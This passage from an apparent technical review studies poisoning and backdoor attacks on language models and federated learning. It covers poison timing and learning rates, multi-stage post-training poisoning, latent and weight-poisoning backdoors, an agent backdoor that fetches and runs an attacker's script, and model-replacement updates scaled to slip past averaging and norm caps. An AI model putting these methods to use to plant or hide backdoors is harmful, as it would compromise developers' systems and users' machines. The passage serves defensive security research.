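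They suspect the learning rate explains both findings. Large steps early in training store new information strongly but also overwrite older information, while small steps late in training do less of both. Chang and colleagues' results support the overwriting claim. OLMo forgot repeated passages more slowly at the late checkpoint, with a decay constant of 0.20 compared with 0.25 or 0.26 earlier, and this difference disappeared when every checkpoint trained at the same learning rate.

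*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, reported that the order of the training data had little impact on memorisation. It counted only passages that the model could continue word for word, whereas Lesci and colleagues measured changes in the probability of the text. They think this difference explains the conflicting results. Neither paper studied backdoors. Many documents teach the model the same backdoor, so it may fade more slowly than a passage the model trained on once.

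### First, last or evenly spread in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the poisoned examples spread evenly through the data, all at the beginning or all at the end. The backdoor was again meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and the data included one refusal for each poisoned example. The datasets had 1,000 or 10,000 examples, and the learning rate stayed constant.

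Poisons worked best when spread evenly through training. Placing them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 of them. With only 20, the attack failed when the poisons came at the end but, according to the main discussion of these results, succeeded when they came at the beginning. This is odd, because both models trained on the same examples, and the one poisoned first then trained on thousands of clean examples that could have weakened the backdoor.

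Souly and colleagues have no good explanation. They suggest that harmless fine-tuning somehow changes the weights in a way that makes a backdoor harder to learn but doesn't fully remove one the model has already learned. As support, they note that late poisoning needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000.

However, the paper is inconsistent about early poisons. Souly and colleagues write in the text that 20 are sufficient, but in the captions to the same results they call early poisons "mostly ineffective". Both could be true if a few early poisons leave a weak backdoor and adding more barely strengthens it, because later clean training weakens it. Early poisons would then do better than late ones when there are 20 and worse when there are 100.

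Chance may also affect these comparisons, because each point is the median of five runs and results can vary from run to run near the minimum number of poisons needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a backdoor in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Near the threshold of 750 to 1,000 poisons for that attack, the random seed determined whether the backdoor worked, and the training loss did not indicate whether it would.

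Spreading the poisons out may have worked best partly because more gradient steps then included a poison. Training used batches of 32, so 20 poisons and their 20 refusals fill little more than one batch when grouped together. Spread through 10,000 examples, the same 20 poisons affect nearly 20 separate steps. This can't explain why placing the poisons at the beginning and at the end gave different results, since they were equally concentrated in both cases.

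Souly and colleagues poisoned a model at the start, then continued fine-tuning it on up to 100,000 clean examples. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero regardless of how many poisoned examples they had used. At 32 examples per batch, 100,000 examples take about 3,100 steps, although the paper gives 32,000. Pythia's backdoors had faded more slowly over a similar number of pretraining steps, but the models, behaviours and learning rates all differed.

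### The learning rate

When Souly and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a learning rate that fell steadily during training, late poisons largely stopped working, while evenly spread poisons worked about as well as before. If the rate falls to zero over 10,000 examples, the last 200 (100 poisons and 100 refusals) train at an average of 1% of the starting rate, so they have little effect on the weights. Whether a fine-tuning attacker benefits from having examples come last therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule, and both kinds are common. Pythia could still learn the backdoor at the end of pretraining, when its rate was lowest, but the researchers used batches made up entirely of poisons.

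The effect also appears when the learning rate stays fixed during training and the poisons are evenly spread. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of them language-switching poisons, and varied the multiplier from 16 to 1. Passing an 80% success rate took 20 poisons at a multiplier of 16 and 90 at a multiplier of 1.

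Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisons needed from 90 to 20. If only the total distance the poisons moved the weights mattered, the number would have fallen to about six. The smaller drop again suggests that a model needs a minimum number of separate steps.

Llama also needed fewer poisons at higher learning rates, and *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found the same tendency with other harmful data. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples with 10 to 100 poisons, at five learning rates and for up to five passes through the data. Higher learning rates and more passes generally made the models more harmful. Every attack had little effect at the lowest settings, and all worked about equally well at the highest, so the choice of attack mattered only in between. An attacker who supplies examples to someone else's training run cannot choose the learning rate or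 the number of passes.

### Poisons in successive post-training stages

A model can also encounter poisoned data in more than one stage of post-training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They tried to make the final model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present.

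The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data consisted of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. To poison an example, the researchers added the trigger to a harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave the attack a success rate above 90% right after SFT.

The next stage was either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning). Both used preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. DPO trains the model directly on the pairs, while PPO uses them to train a separate reward model, which then scores the model's answers. To poison a pair, the researchers added the trigger to the request and swapped the better and worse answers.

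Clean DPO or PPO reduced the success of the SFT backdoor to almost zero in every model. DPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate, so large weight updates are unlikely to be the main reason. The clean pairs didn't contain the trigger, but they taught the models to prefer harmless answers, which is directly relevant to the planted behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, DPO barely changed the success of backdoors planted in pretraining.

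Poisoning both stages worked much better than poisoning SFT alone. The table gives success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model after DPO.

| Poisoned share of SFT refusals | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | ASR after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive and conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget of 1.5% does better to divide it. But the percentages refer to different datasets. In SFT, 0.5% is about 22 examples, while the preference dataset has tens of thousands of pairs, so 0.5% of it is at least 100. The divided attack therefore used fewer poisons in total than the DPO-only attack that reached 92.8%, which makes its success more impressive than the equal percentages suggest. "Additive" is also a loose description, because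 SFT poisons alone had no effect after clean DPO. The last row of the table shows that they couldn't make up for too few poisons in DPO either.

PPO was harder to poison. Swapping 5% of the pairs had almost no effect when SFT was clean. Combined with SFT poisons, the swaps produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, even when the researchers swapped 10%. They call this result complementary because the attack worked only when both stages were poisoned.

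These attacks used the same trigger in both stages, as a single attacker or a coordinated group could. Sanderson and colleagues also tested a different trigger in each stage, as independent attackers would use. They scored Llama's answers with an unpoisoned reward model, which gave more harmful answers lower scores. After SFT and DPO, answers to harmful requests without a trigger averaged 1.14. The SFT trigger lowered the average to 0.44, and the DPO trigger lowered it to −5.23. Scores with both triggers in the request closely matched those with the DPO trigger alone, so the later poison dominated and there was no sign that the two attacks strengthened each other.

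### Whether the earlier backdoor is still there

Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean DPO or PPO deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments don't fully establish this, because the second set of poisons arrived during the stage that would otherwise have suppressed the backdoor. The later poisons may have kept the backdoor active rather than reactivated it.

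A three-stage experiment separates these possibilities better. When the researchers poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO and then ran PPO with 5% of the pairs poisoned, the backdoor largely failed to return. When they poisoned DPO as well as SFT, or instead of it, the backdoor persisted into PPO. A clean stage in between can therefore stop the effect of earlier poisoning from carrying over, at least for this backdoor and this amount of poison.

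The evidence for dormant backdoors is stronger in image classifiers. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied several published methods for removing backdoors, then retrained the cleaned models for five passes on 1,000 images, including a few poisoned images, fewer than 1% of the number used in the original attack. The backdoor soon returned, with average success rates of about 82% and 85% after two of the best removal methods. Models that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same retraining, so the cleaned models must have retained something of it.

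Two methods kept the success rate low even after this retraining. One trained the model on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, which requires the defender to know the trigger. The other, designed by Min and colleagues, uses a reconstructed trigger and pushes the weights further from those of the backdoored model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a model that handles both images and text, where as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high success rate after standard defences.

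A later backdoor can also erase an earlier one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this as a defence, in which the developer plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. When the model had up to four backdoors planted together, the new one erased only about 36%. Successive poisons can reinforce each other when they share a trigger and a goal, but poisons with different aims may coexist or cancel out.

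### Comparing pretraining with fine-tuning

Even if pretrained and random weights were equally easy to poison, a difference in learning rate alone could produce a gap like the 2.8-fold one between 250 pretraining documents and 90 fine-tuning examples. Changing the learning rate changed the number of examples needed to poison GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 4.5.

Fine-tuning poisons also benefit from arriving late in a model's overall training. Researchers usually measure their effect as soon as fine-tuning ends, when the model may have trained on only a few thousand clean examples since the first poison. The effect of a poison that arrives halfway through pretraining has to survive the other half and then post-training. A pretraining attacker generally can't control when the poison arrives, since the developer decides the order of the data, whereas a malicious client in federated learning can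 wait for a late round.

Poisoning late in pretraining can closely resemble poisoning during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues tested poisoning near the end of Pythia's pretraining and compared it to poisoning at the end of fine-tuning, because the model had already learned nearly everything it was going to learn and little clean training followed. A fair comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning would therefore have to match the number of poisoned steps and the amount of clean training afterwards, as well as the model, behaviour and learning rate.

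## Does a poison planted in pretraining survive later training?

A backdoor planted in a language model's pretraining helps an attacker only if it still works after post-training. Some models pretrained on poisoned text still produced gibberish, repeated private prompts or ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared, even after SFT and preference training on clean data. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, planted in a similar way, no longer had a measurable effect on safety after post-training. Most of the surviving backdoors were also planted with far more than the 250 poisoned documents that can be enough to plant one.

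The earliest evidence comes from poisoned checkpoints, which victims download and fine-tune, alone or in a federation. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has much more control than one who can only add text to a web crawl.

### Poisoned checkpoints

*BadNets* (2017), the source of the patch backdoor described earlier, also tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. In its scenario, an attacker trains a backdoored classifier for US traffic signs and uploads it to a public repository. A user downloads it and retrains it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The backdoor has survived if the Swedish classifier still misbehaves when a sign carries the trigger.

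Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, argued that ordinary backdoors are badly suited to pretrained models that users adapt to new tasks. These backdoors connect the trigger to one of the model's output classes, but a user with a new task replaces the layer that produces those classes. The class the attacker wants to target may also not exist in the published model.

Their alternative, the latent backdoor, connects the trigger to features inside the network. Suppose the attacker wants a company's future face-recognition system to mistake anyone for a particular employee. The attacker starts from a public face-recognition model and a few dozen photos of the employee, and adjusts the colours of a small square until any photo with the square on it has roughly the employee's features at a chosen internal layer, k. Then the attacker trains the network's weights to bring the features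 closer still, by minimising

J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ D(Fₖ(x with trigger), φ)

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss for image x with label y, Fₖ is the list of features at layer k, and φ is the employee's typical features at that layer. D measures how far apart the two lists are, and λ sets the balance between the terms. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, so the published model has no class for the employee and testing its classes does not reveal the attack.

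The company later fine-tunes the model on clean photos of its staff, which completes the backdoor. The new last layer learns to identify the employee by their features, and since the trigger produces the same features, the model now identifies images with the trigger as the employee too. In tests on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, the trigger worked 96.6% to 100% of the time. With a single photo of the target, average success ranged from 46.6% to 92.4%.

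These backdoors survive only if the user leaves the altered layers unchanged. In the face-recognition test, the backdoor was at the 14th of 16 layers. It worked every time when the user froze the first 14 or 15 layers, but never when training could change any layer before the 14th. Many users froze that many layers because tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last one, and an attacker can repeat that advice in the model's instructions. Training every layer removes the backdoor, but it can lower accuracy if the user has little data.

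End-to-end fine-tuning of a language model changes every layer, so by this reasoning it should remove a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that one can survive it. They looked at a single step of the user's training. Let ℓₚ be the loss on inputs with the trigger, which is low when the backdoor works, and ℓᵤ the loss on the user's clean data. With learning rate α, the step changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

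−α (∇ℓₚ · ∇ℓᵤ)

The backdoor weakens if the two gradients point in opposite directions, and stays as it was if they are at right angles.

A model might have just two weights, one used for all text and one used only for the trigger word. The user's data doesn't contain the trigger word, so its gradient might be (2, 0). If the backdoor depends only on the trigger's weight, the gradient of its loss might be (0, 3). The dot product of the two gradients is then zero, and fine-tuning has almost no effect on the backdoor. If the backdoor also needs the shared weight to move in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, its gradient might be (−1, 3). The dot product is then −2, so at a learning rate of 0.01 each step adds about 0.02 to the backdoor's loss.

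Kurita and colleagues exploited this by adding a penalty to the attacker's training whenever the two gradients opposed each other. They also chose rare words as triggers, because clean fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model). They replaced those embeddings with ones typical of the class the attacker wanted. The table gives success rates for BERT, an early Google language model, after clean fine-tuning of all its weights. The attacker in these tests knew the user's data.

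| How the attacker made the checkpoint | Sentiment task, standard settings | Sentiment task, higher learning rate and smaller batches | Toxicity task, standard settings | Toxicity task, higher learning rate and smaller batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on poisoned data | 100% | 39.5% | 99.2% | 56.7% |
| With the gradient penalty | 100% | 50.5% | 100% | 64.2% |
| With the penalty and new embeddings | 100% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

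The attack in the top row is the closest to data poisoning, since someone who only supplies examples can't add penalties or edit embeddings. Its backdoor survived gentle fine-tuning almost intact, but lost roughly half its strength when the user raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch from 32 examples to 8. The higher learning rate seems to explain most of the drop. Raising the learning rate alone reduced the success rate of the strongest sentiment attack to 65%, whereas using smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. The harsher settings also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy on the sentiment task by two points.

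Spam detection was harder to attack without being noticed. Under standard settings, ordinary training on poisoned data got 97.1% of spam with the trigger past the filter, but cut the filter's score on normal email from 99.0 to 41.0 out of 100. The method with the penalty and new embeddings kept the score at 98.8 but got only 57.8% of the spam through, perhaps because most of the spam in that dataset was so obvious. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) uses an idea similar to the latent backdoor. It reports that fine-tuning removes backdoors in a language model's higher layers, so its attack plants them in the first layers.

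### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

An attacker who only supplies documents can't choose which weights will hold the backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this weaker attacker in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied SFT and DPO to each model using clean, public helpfulness and safety data.

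The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers used the chat formats of five existing models and avoided the one used in their own post-training, because an outsider wouldn't know how the developer would later format chats. They planted a different behaviour in each set of models.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After clean SFT and DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
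| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | All but the smallest model leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false comparison as fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

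Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if they can still measure a difference from an unpoisoned model, so the term covers both a backdoor that works nearly every time and a modest shift in preferences. For the last row, they wrote 50 questions for each of 100 comparisons, trained the models on 40 and tested them on the other 10. Because the effect appeared on questions outside the training set, the models had learned more than fixed sentences.

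The harmful-request backdoor still had some effect after post-training, though not the one the attacker wanted. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models behaved very differently from clean models and often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently, since they had trained on only about 5% of the data available for OLMo, the open model whose design they copied.

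The preference result may depend on the amount of poison or its format. Graf and colleagues used comment-style poisons that made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and found that later fine-tuning removed most of the shift. Zhang's poisons were a hundred times as common and were written as chats.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at lower doses of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. It clearly persisted down to 0.001%, or one million tokens, but did not clearly persist at 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from their results whether survival depends on the quantity of poison or on its share of the training data.

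### Safety training that opposes the behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the paper fine-tuned backdoors into an Anthropic Claude model, and these survived standard post-training. They were more persistent in larger models and in models with a hidden chain of thought (reasoning the model writes out but the user doesn't see). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models.

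Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the failure of their own harmful-request backdoor, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, and Zhang and colleagues question whether an attacker could realistically get that kind of access. The planted behaviours also differed. The models in *Sleeper Agents* inserted vulnerabilities into code or repeated a hostile sentence, whereas Zhang and colleagues' backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

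Souly and colleagues tested later training that directly opposed their language-switching backdoor. To simulate alignment training, they assembled 2,000 examples in which the user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. German answers stood in for harmful ones, so training on these examples was equivalent to teaching a model to respond harmlessly to dangerous requests.

The researchers tried training on alignment examples with two GPT-3.5-turbo models, which had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000 fine-tuning examples. A hundred alignment examples were enough to cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 30%, though it didn't reach zero. In Pythia, which had learned the backdoor in continued pretraining, the ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not the researchers had first taught the model to follow instructions with 52,000 ordinary examples.

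This training didn't include the trigger, but it taught the models not to produce German in exactly the situations where they otherwise would. A real developer doesn't know what an attacker has planted and has no reason to suppress German. Developers do train models to refuse harmful requests, so the test is informative about backdoors that make a model comply with such requests, but it is much weaker evidence about other backdoors.

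Souly and colleagues' paper also shouldn't count as evidence that poisoning survives later training. They say they did not assess persistence through realistic post-training, and in simulated post-training their backdoors mostly disappeared. Hu and colleagues write that both this paper and Zhang's show poisoned behaviours surviving SFT and DPO, but that is true only of Zhang's.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

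Hu and colleagues followed a poison through the whole process of building an AI agent. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, at 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They trained each model three times with different random seeds.

None of the post-training data was poisoned. SFT used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about working in a computer terminal. DPO used 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers on safety. The last stage, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, trained the models on 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check. GRPO generates several answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the others.

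The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is fixed, but the attacker can change the script at any time, so one memorised command lets the attacker run anything on the victim's machine. The researchers tested both of the triggers described earlier, a rare string and ordinary text, which in this case was any file path containing a particular company's name.

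The headline measure is Pass@32. For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the researchers let the agent answer 32 times and counted the prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one answer contained the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this fits the threat, because an agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. It gives much higher figures than Pass@1, the share of individual answers that contain the command. If every answer had an independent 2% chance of containing it, Pass@32 would be

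1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

The table shows the results when the poisoned documents stated the backdoor as a rule. All figures are averages over three seeds.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 after pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary file path | 600 million | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
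| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 600 million | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the ordinary path as the trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command in about half of its answers. With the rare string, it did so in 1.8%. These answers were concentrated on about a tenth of the prompts, where the backdoor worked fairly often, and it never appeared on the rest. Pass@32, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command, was 10.5%. It would have been about 44% if the 1.8% had been spread evenly over the prompts.

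The attack's success rate was usually low right after pretraining and jumped after SFT, even though the SFT data contained no poison. The test prompts are chat requests to an agent, and a model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned that format or how to respond with a command. The models learned both during SFT, and only then could they act on what they had learned from the poison. A test of a pretrained model may therefore miss a backdoor. The exception is the 30.2% in the table, which comes mostly from a single run that reached 85% before any SFT.

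The controls were mostly good. Models without poison never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of terminal tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. After pretraining, their average score on general benchmarks was within a point of the clean models' at every size, so ordinary testing wouldn't have exposed the backdoor.

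The two triggers came with different kinds of request, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% can't be attributed to the triggers alone. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up on a machine, where downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare string was attached to unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. The paper describes no test of the path-triggered models on setup requests with another company's path. The backdoor worked about equally well on paths that were absent from the poison (92.0% after SFT, against 92.2% on familiar ones), so the models had learned something more general than the specific paths, but it's unclear how much the backdoor depended on the company's name and how much on the type of request.

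### Rules outlast demonstrations

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two forms. Demonstrations were chat transcripts in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command, much like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as a forum answer or a note on a software change, with a passing mention that the trigger calls for the command.

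Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the final Pass@32 with the ordinary path was 92.7% for declarations and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, it was 10.5% for declarations and 0.0% for demonstrations.

The researchers' explanation is that a demonstration teaches a way of replying in chats, and clean post-training consists largely of chats that teach other ways of replying. A declaration teaches something more like a fact. Post-training teaches the agent how to use a terminal but never contradicts that fact, so the agent can still draw on it in a chat format that the poison never used.

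This is plausible but untested. The declarations were also more varied, with 50 writing styles against 20, and variety may help a model apply what it learns in new situations. Demonstrations can also work, as they produced the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors that survived in Zhang and colleagues' models. Imitation may have been enough there because those behaviours are simpler than replying to a trigger with an exact command.

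Declarations are also harder to filter out, because a developer can search pretraining data for chat transcripts more easily than for a false statement in an otherwise normal document.

### How little poison is enough to survive

At 0.1%, the agent poison was about 500,000 documents averaging about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, with one run per setting. The table shows a selection, all with declarations.

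| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Final Pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 600 million | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
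| 1.7 billion | Ordinary file path | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary file path | 100 billion | 250 | 0.0% |

The researchers stress that the backdoor in the largest model survived when poisoned documents made up 0.0005% of the data (the row with 2,500 documents). It survived in the sense that, for 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, at least one of 32 answers contained the command. Without the trigger, none did. The command appeared in 0.07% of individual answers. Using twenty times as many poisoned documents gave a lower result, which the researchers attribute to chance.

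Chance may matter even more. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%. Three models of the same size, trained on a longer corpus with ten times as many poisoned documents, averaged 4.0%, and none exceeded 9.4%. Single runs at these rates vary too much to establish a threshold.

None of the models trained on 250 poisoned documents had a working backdoor at any stage after SFT. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, whose documents were about eight times as long. Their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is closer to the 500,000 tokens in the 2,500 documents here. The comparison does suggest that teaching a model to run a specific command takes more poison than teaching it to write gibberish, at least if the behaviour has to last through post-training. It also shows that the number of poisoned documents is of little use without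 their length and what they teach.

### Why some backdoors survive

These experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the size of the model, and whether the later training involves that behaviour. No study has varied these factors separately, so what follows is inference.

Whether a backdoor survives depends mostly on the content of the later training. A gradient step changes a model a lot when its output is far from the desired one, and very little when the output is already right. A pretrained model will often comply with a harmful request even without a trigger, so safety training has to suppress that tendency strongly, which is likely to weaken a backdoor that relies on it. Training on German questions answered in English is likely to weaken a backdoor that produces German in the same way. Backdoors that produce gibberish or the attacker's command are more likely to survive. Without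 the trigger, the poisoned model already writes sensible text and ordinary commands, so training on clean examples changes the weights behind the backdoor very little. In Kurita and colleagues' formula, this corresponds to an inner product close to zero between the gradients of the poisoning loss and the later training loss.

This account would also explain why clean DPO nearly removed Sanderson and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor but left the command backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agent unchanged. However, Hu and colleagues ran DPO for only about 220 steps, at a fortieth of SFT's peak learning rate, so it might not have removed a harmful-request backdoor either.

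The effect of model size is harder to interpret. In both *Sleeper Agents* and the agent experiments, the surviving backdoors were stronger in larger models, but Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for prompt repetition. Size alone doesn't ensure that a backdoor survives, since the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model lost its German backdoor almost completely.

Larger models may also learn the backdoor more strongly at first without retaining it any better. In the agent experiments, the differences between sizes were already there after SFT, the first stage at which the researchers could measure the backdoor properly, and the averages for the ordinary path hardly changed after that at any size. That is what one would expect if larger models had learned more from the same poison, as most of the models did in Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

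Whether a planted backdoor survives may depend less on the stage at which the poison enters than on whether the developer's later training happens to counteract the poisoned behavior. A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive more stages than one planted in fine-tuning, which should make fine-tuning the safer choice for an attacker. But Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor nearly vanished after one clean stage, while the agent's command survived three.

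## What can a malicious participant in federated learning do that a data poisoner cannot?

A malicious client can send the server any update, including one that no ordinary training would produce. With a large enough update, one client can plant a backdoor in a single round. A data poisoner can influence the model only through the gradients that honest software computes from the poisoned examples. Whether this difference is fundamental depends on what else the attacker can do, especially whether they can watch the model and adapt to it.

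### Averaging dilutes poisoned data

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used ordinary data poisoning as the baseline for their own attack. The malicious client trains on a mixture of normal and backdoored examples and returns the resulting update, which averaging then dilutes. Their version of the averaging formula divides by n, the total number of clients, and not by m, the number selected for the round:

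wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / n) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

In the image experiment, the server selected 10 of 100 participants each round (m = 10, n = 100). Its learning rate η was 1, so it multiplied each update by η/n, or 1/100, before adding it to the global model.

Suppose one of the model's weights is now 2.0 and would be 2.5 in a model with the backdoor. The malicious client's update for that weight is 0.5, which moves the global model's weight by only 0.005. Honest clients' updates can undo that change in later rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor planted this way soon disappeared from the global model, so the server had to select the attacker often, and even then the poisoning was very slow.

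### Model replacement

Their own attack, model replacement, compensates for the averaging. Let x be the weights of a backdoored model that the attacker wants to become the next global model. If the attacker is client m, the update Δₘ must satisfy

x = wₜ + (η / n) × (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ₋₁ + Δₘ)

Solving for Δₘ gives

Δₘ = (n / η) × (x − wₜ) − (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ₋₁)

The attacker doesn't know the other clients' updates. But as the global model converges, those updates increasingly reflect the quirks of each client's data and mostly cancel out. The attacker can therefore leave them out:

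Δₘ ≈ (n / η) × (x − wₜ)

The attacker trains a backdoor into the global model it receives, then multiplies the change in each weight by n/η. With 100 clients (n) and a server rate (η) of 1, the factor is 100, so the update for the weight in the example becomes 50 instead of 0.5. The server divides this by 100 and adds the resulting 0.5 to the weight, which gives the 2.5 the attacker wanted. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.2 rather than zero, the result is 2.502.

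A larger federation doesn't necessarily require a larger factor, because the server has to raise η as the number of clients grows for any client's update to have an effect. The word-prediction experiment had 83,293 clients and an η of 800, so the factor was again about 100. If a server replaced the global model with the average of ten selected clients' models, the factor would be 10.

An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the factor each time the server selects them, then test the backdoor on the next global model they receive. The factor doesn't have to be exact, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy and larger ones didn't ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

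### A very large update

The scaled update is easy to spot if the server can see individual updates. In the example, an honest client might submit a change of 0.5 to the weight, while the attacker submits a change of 50.

A server can also limit the size of every update. If an update's length, ‖Δ‖, is above a cap S, the server shrinks the update to length S without changing its direction. With a cap of 1, the honest client's 0.5 is unaffected, but the attacker's 50 becomes 1. The global weight then moves by 0.01, or 2% of the distance to the attacker's value. The attacker would need 50 such updates to cover the full distance, even if no honest client pulled the weight back. The attack is still possible with a cap, but it takes more malicious clients or more rounds.

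The attacker can respond by finding a backdoored model closer to the current one, so that x − wₜ is small. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this on images by starting at half the honest clients' learning rate and cutting it tenfold every two passes through the data. They also tried adding a penalty to the attacker's loss for anything the server might consider abnormal. The attacker can also choose a backdoor that needs a smaller update. Replacing a common word in a trigger sentence with a rare one halved the length of the update, from 53.3 to 26.7.

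Several malicious clients can also split the attack among themselves. When five of the 100 clients in a word-prediction round were malicious, each of their updates stayed within the range of honest ones, and the backdoor still worked half the time.

Attackers who only want to damage the model don't need large updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack called ALIE, short for "a little is enough". The attacker estimates how much honest updates vary at each weight, then shifts the malicious updates by an amount that still looks plausible.

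### How many clients each attack needs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with data poisoning on two tasks. When the server selected one malicious client in one round, model replacement immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, while data poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor. Even a word-prediction backdoor that they considered fairly poor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

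On CIFAR-10, average backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds was as high when 1% of the clients used model replacement as when 20% used data poisoning.

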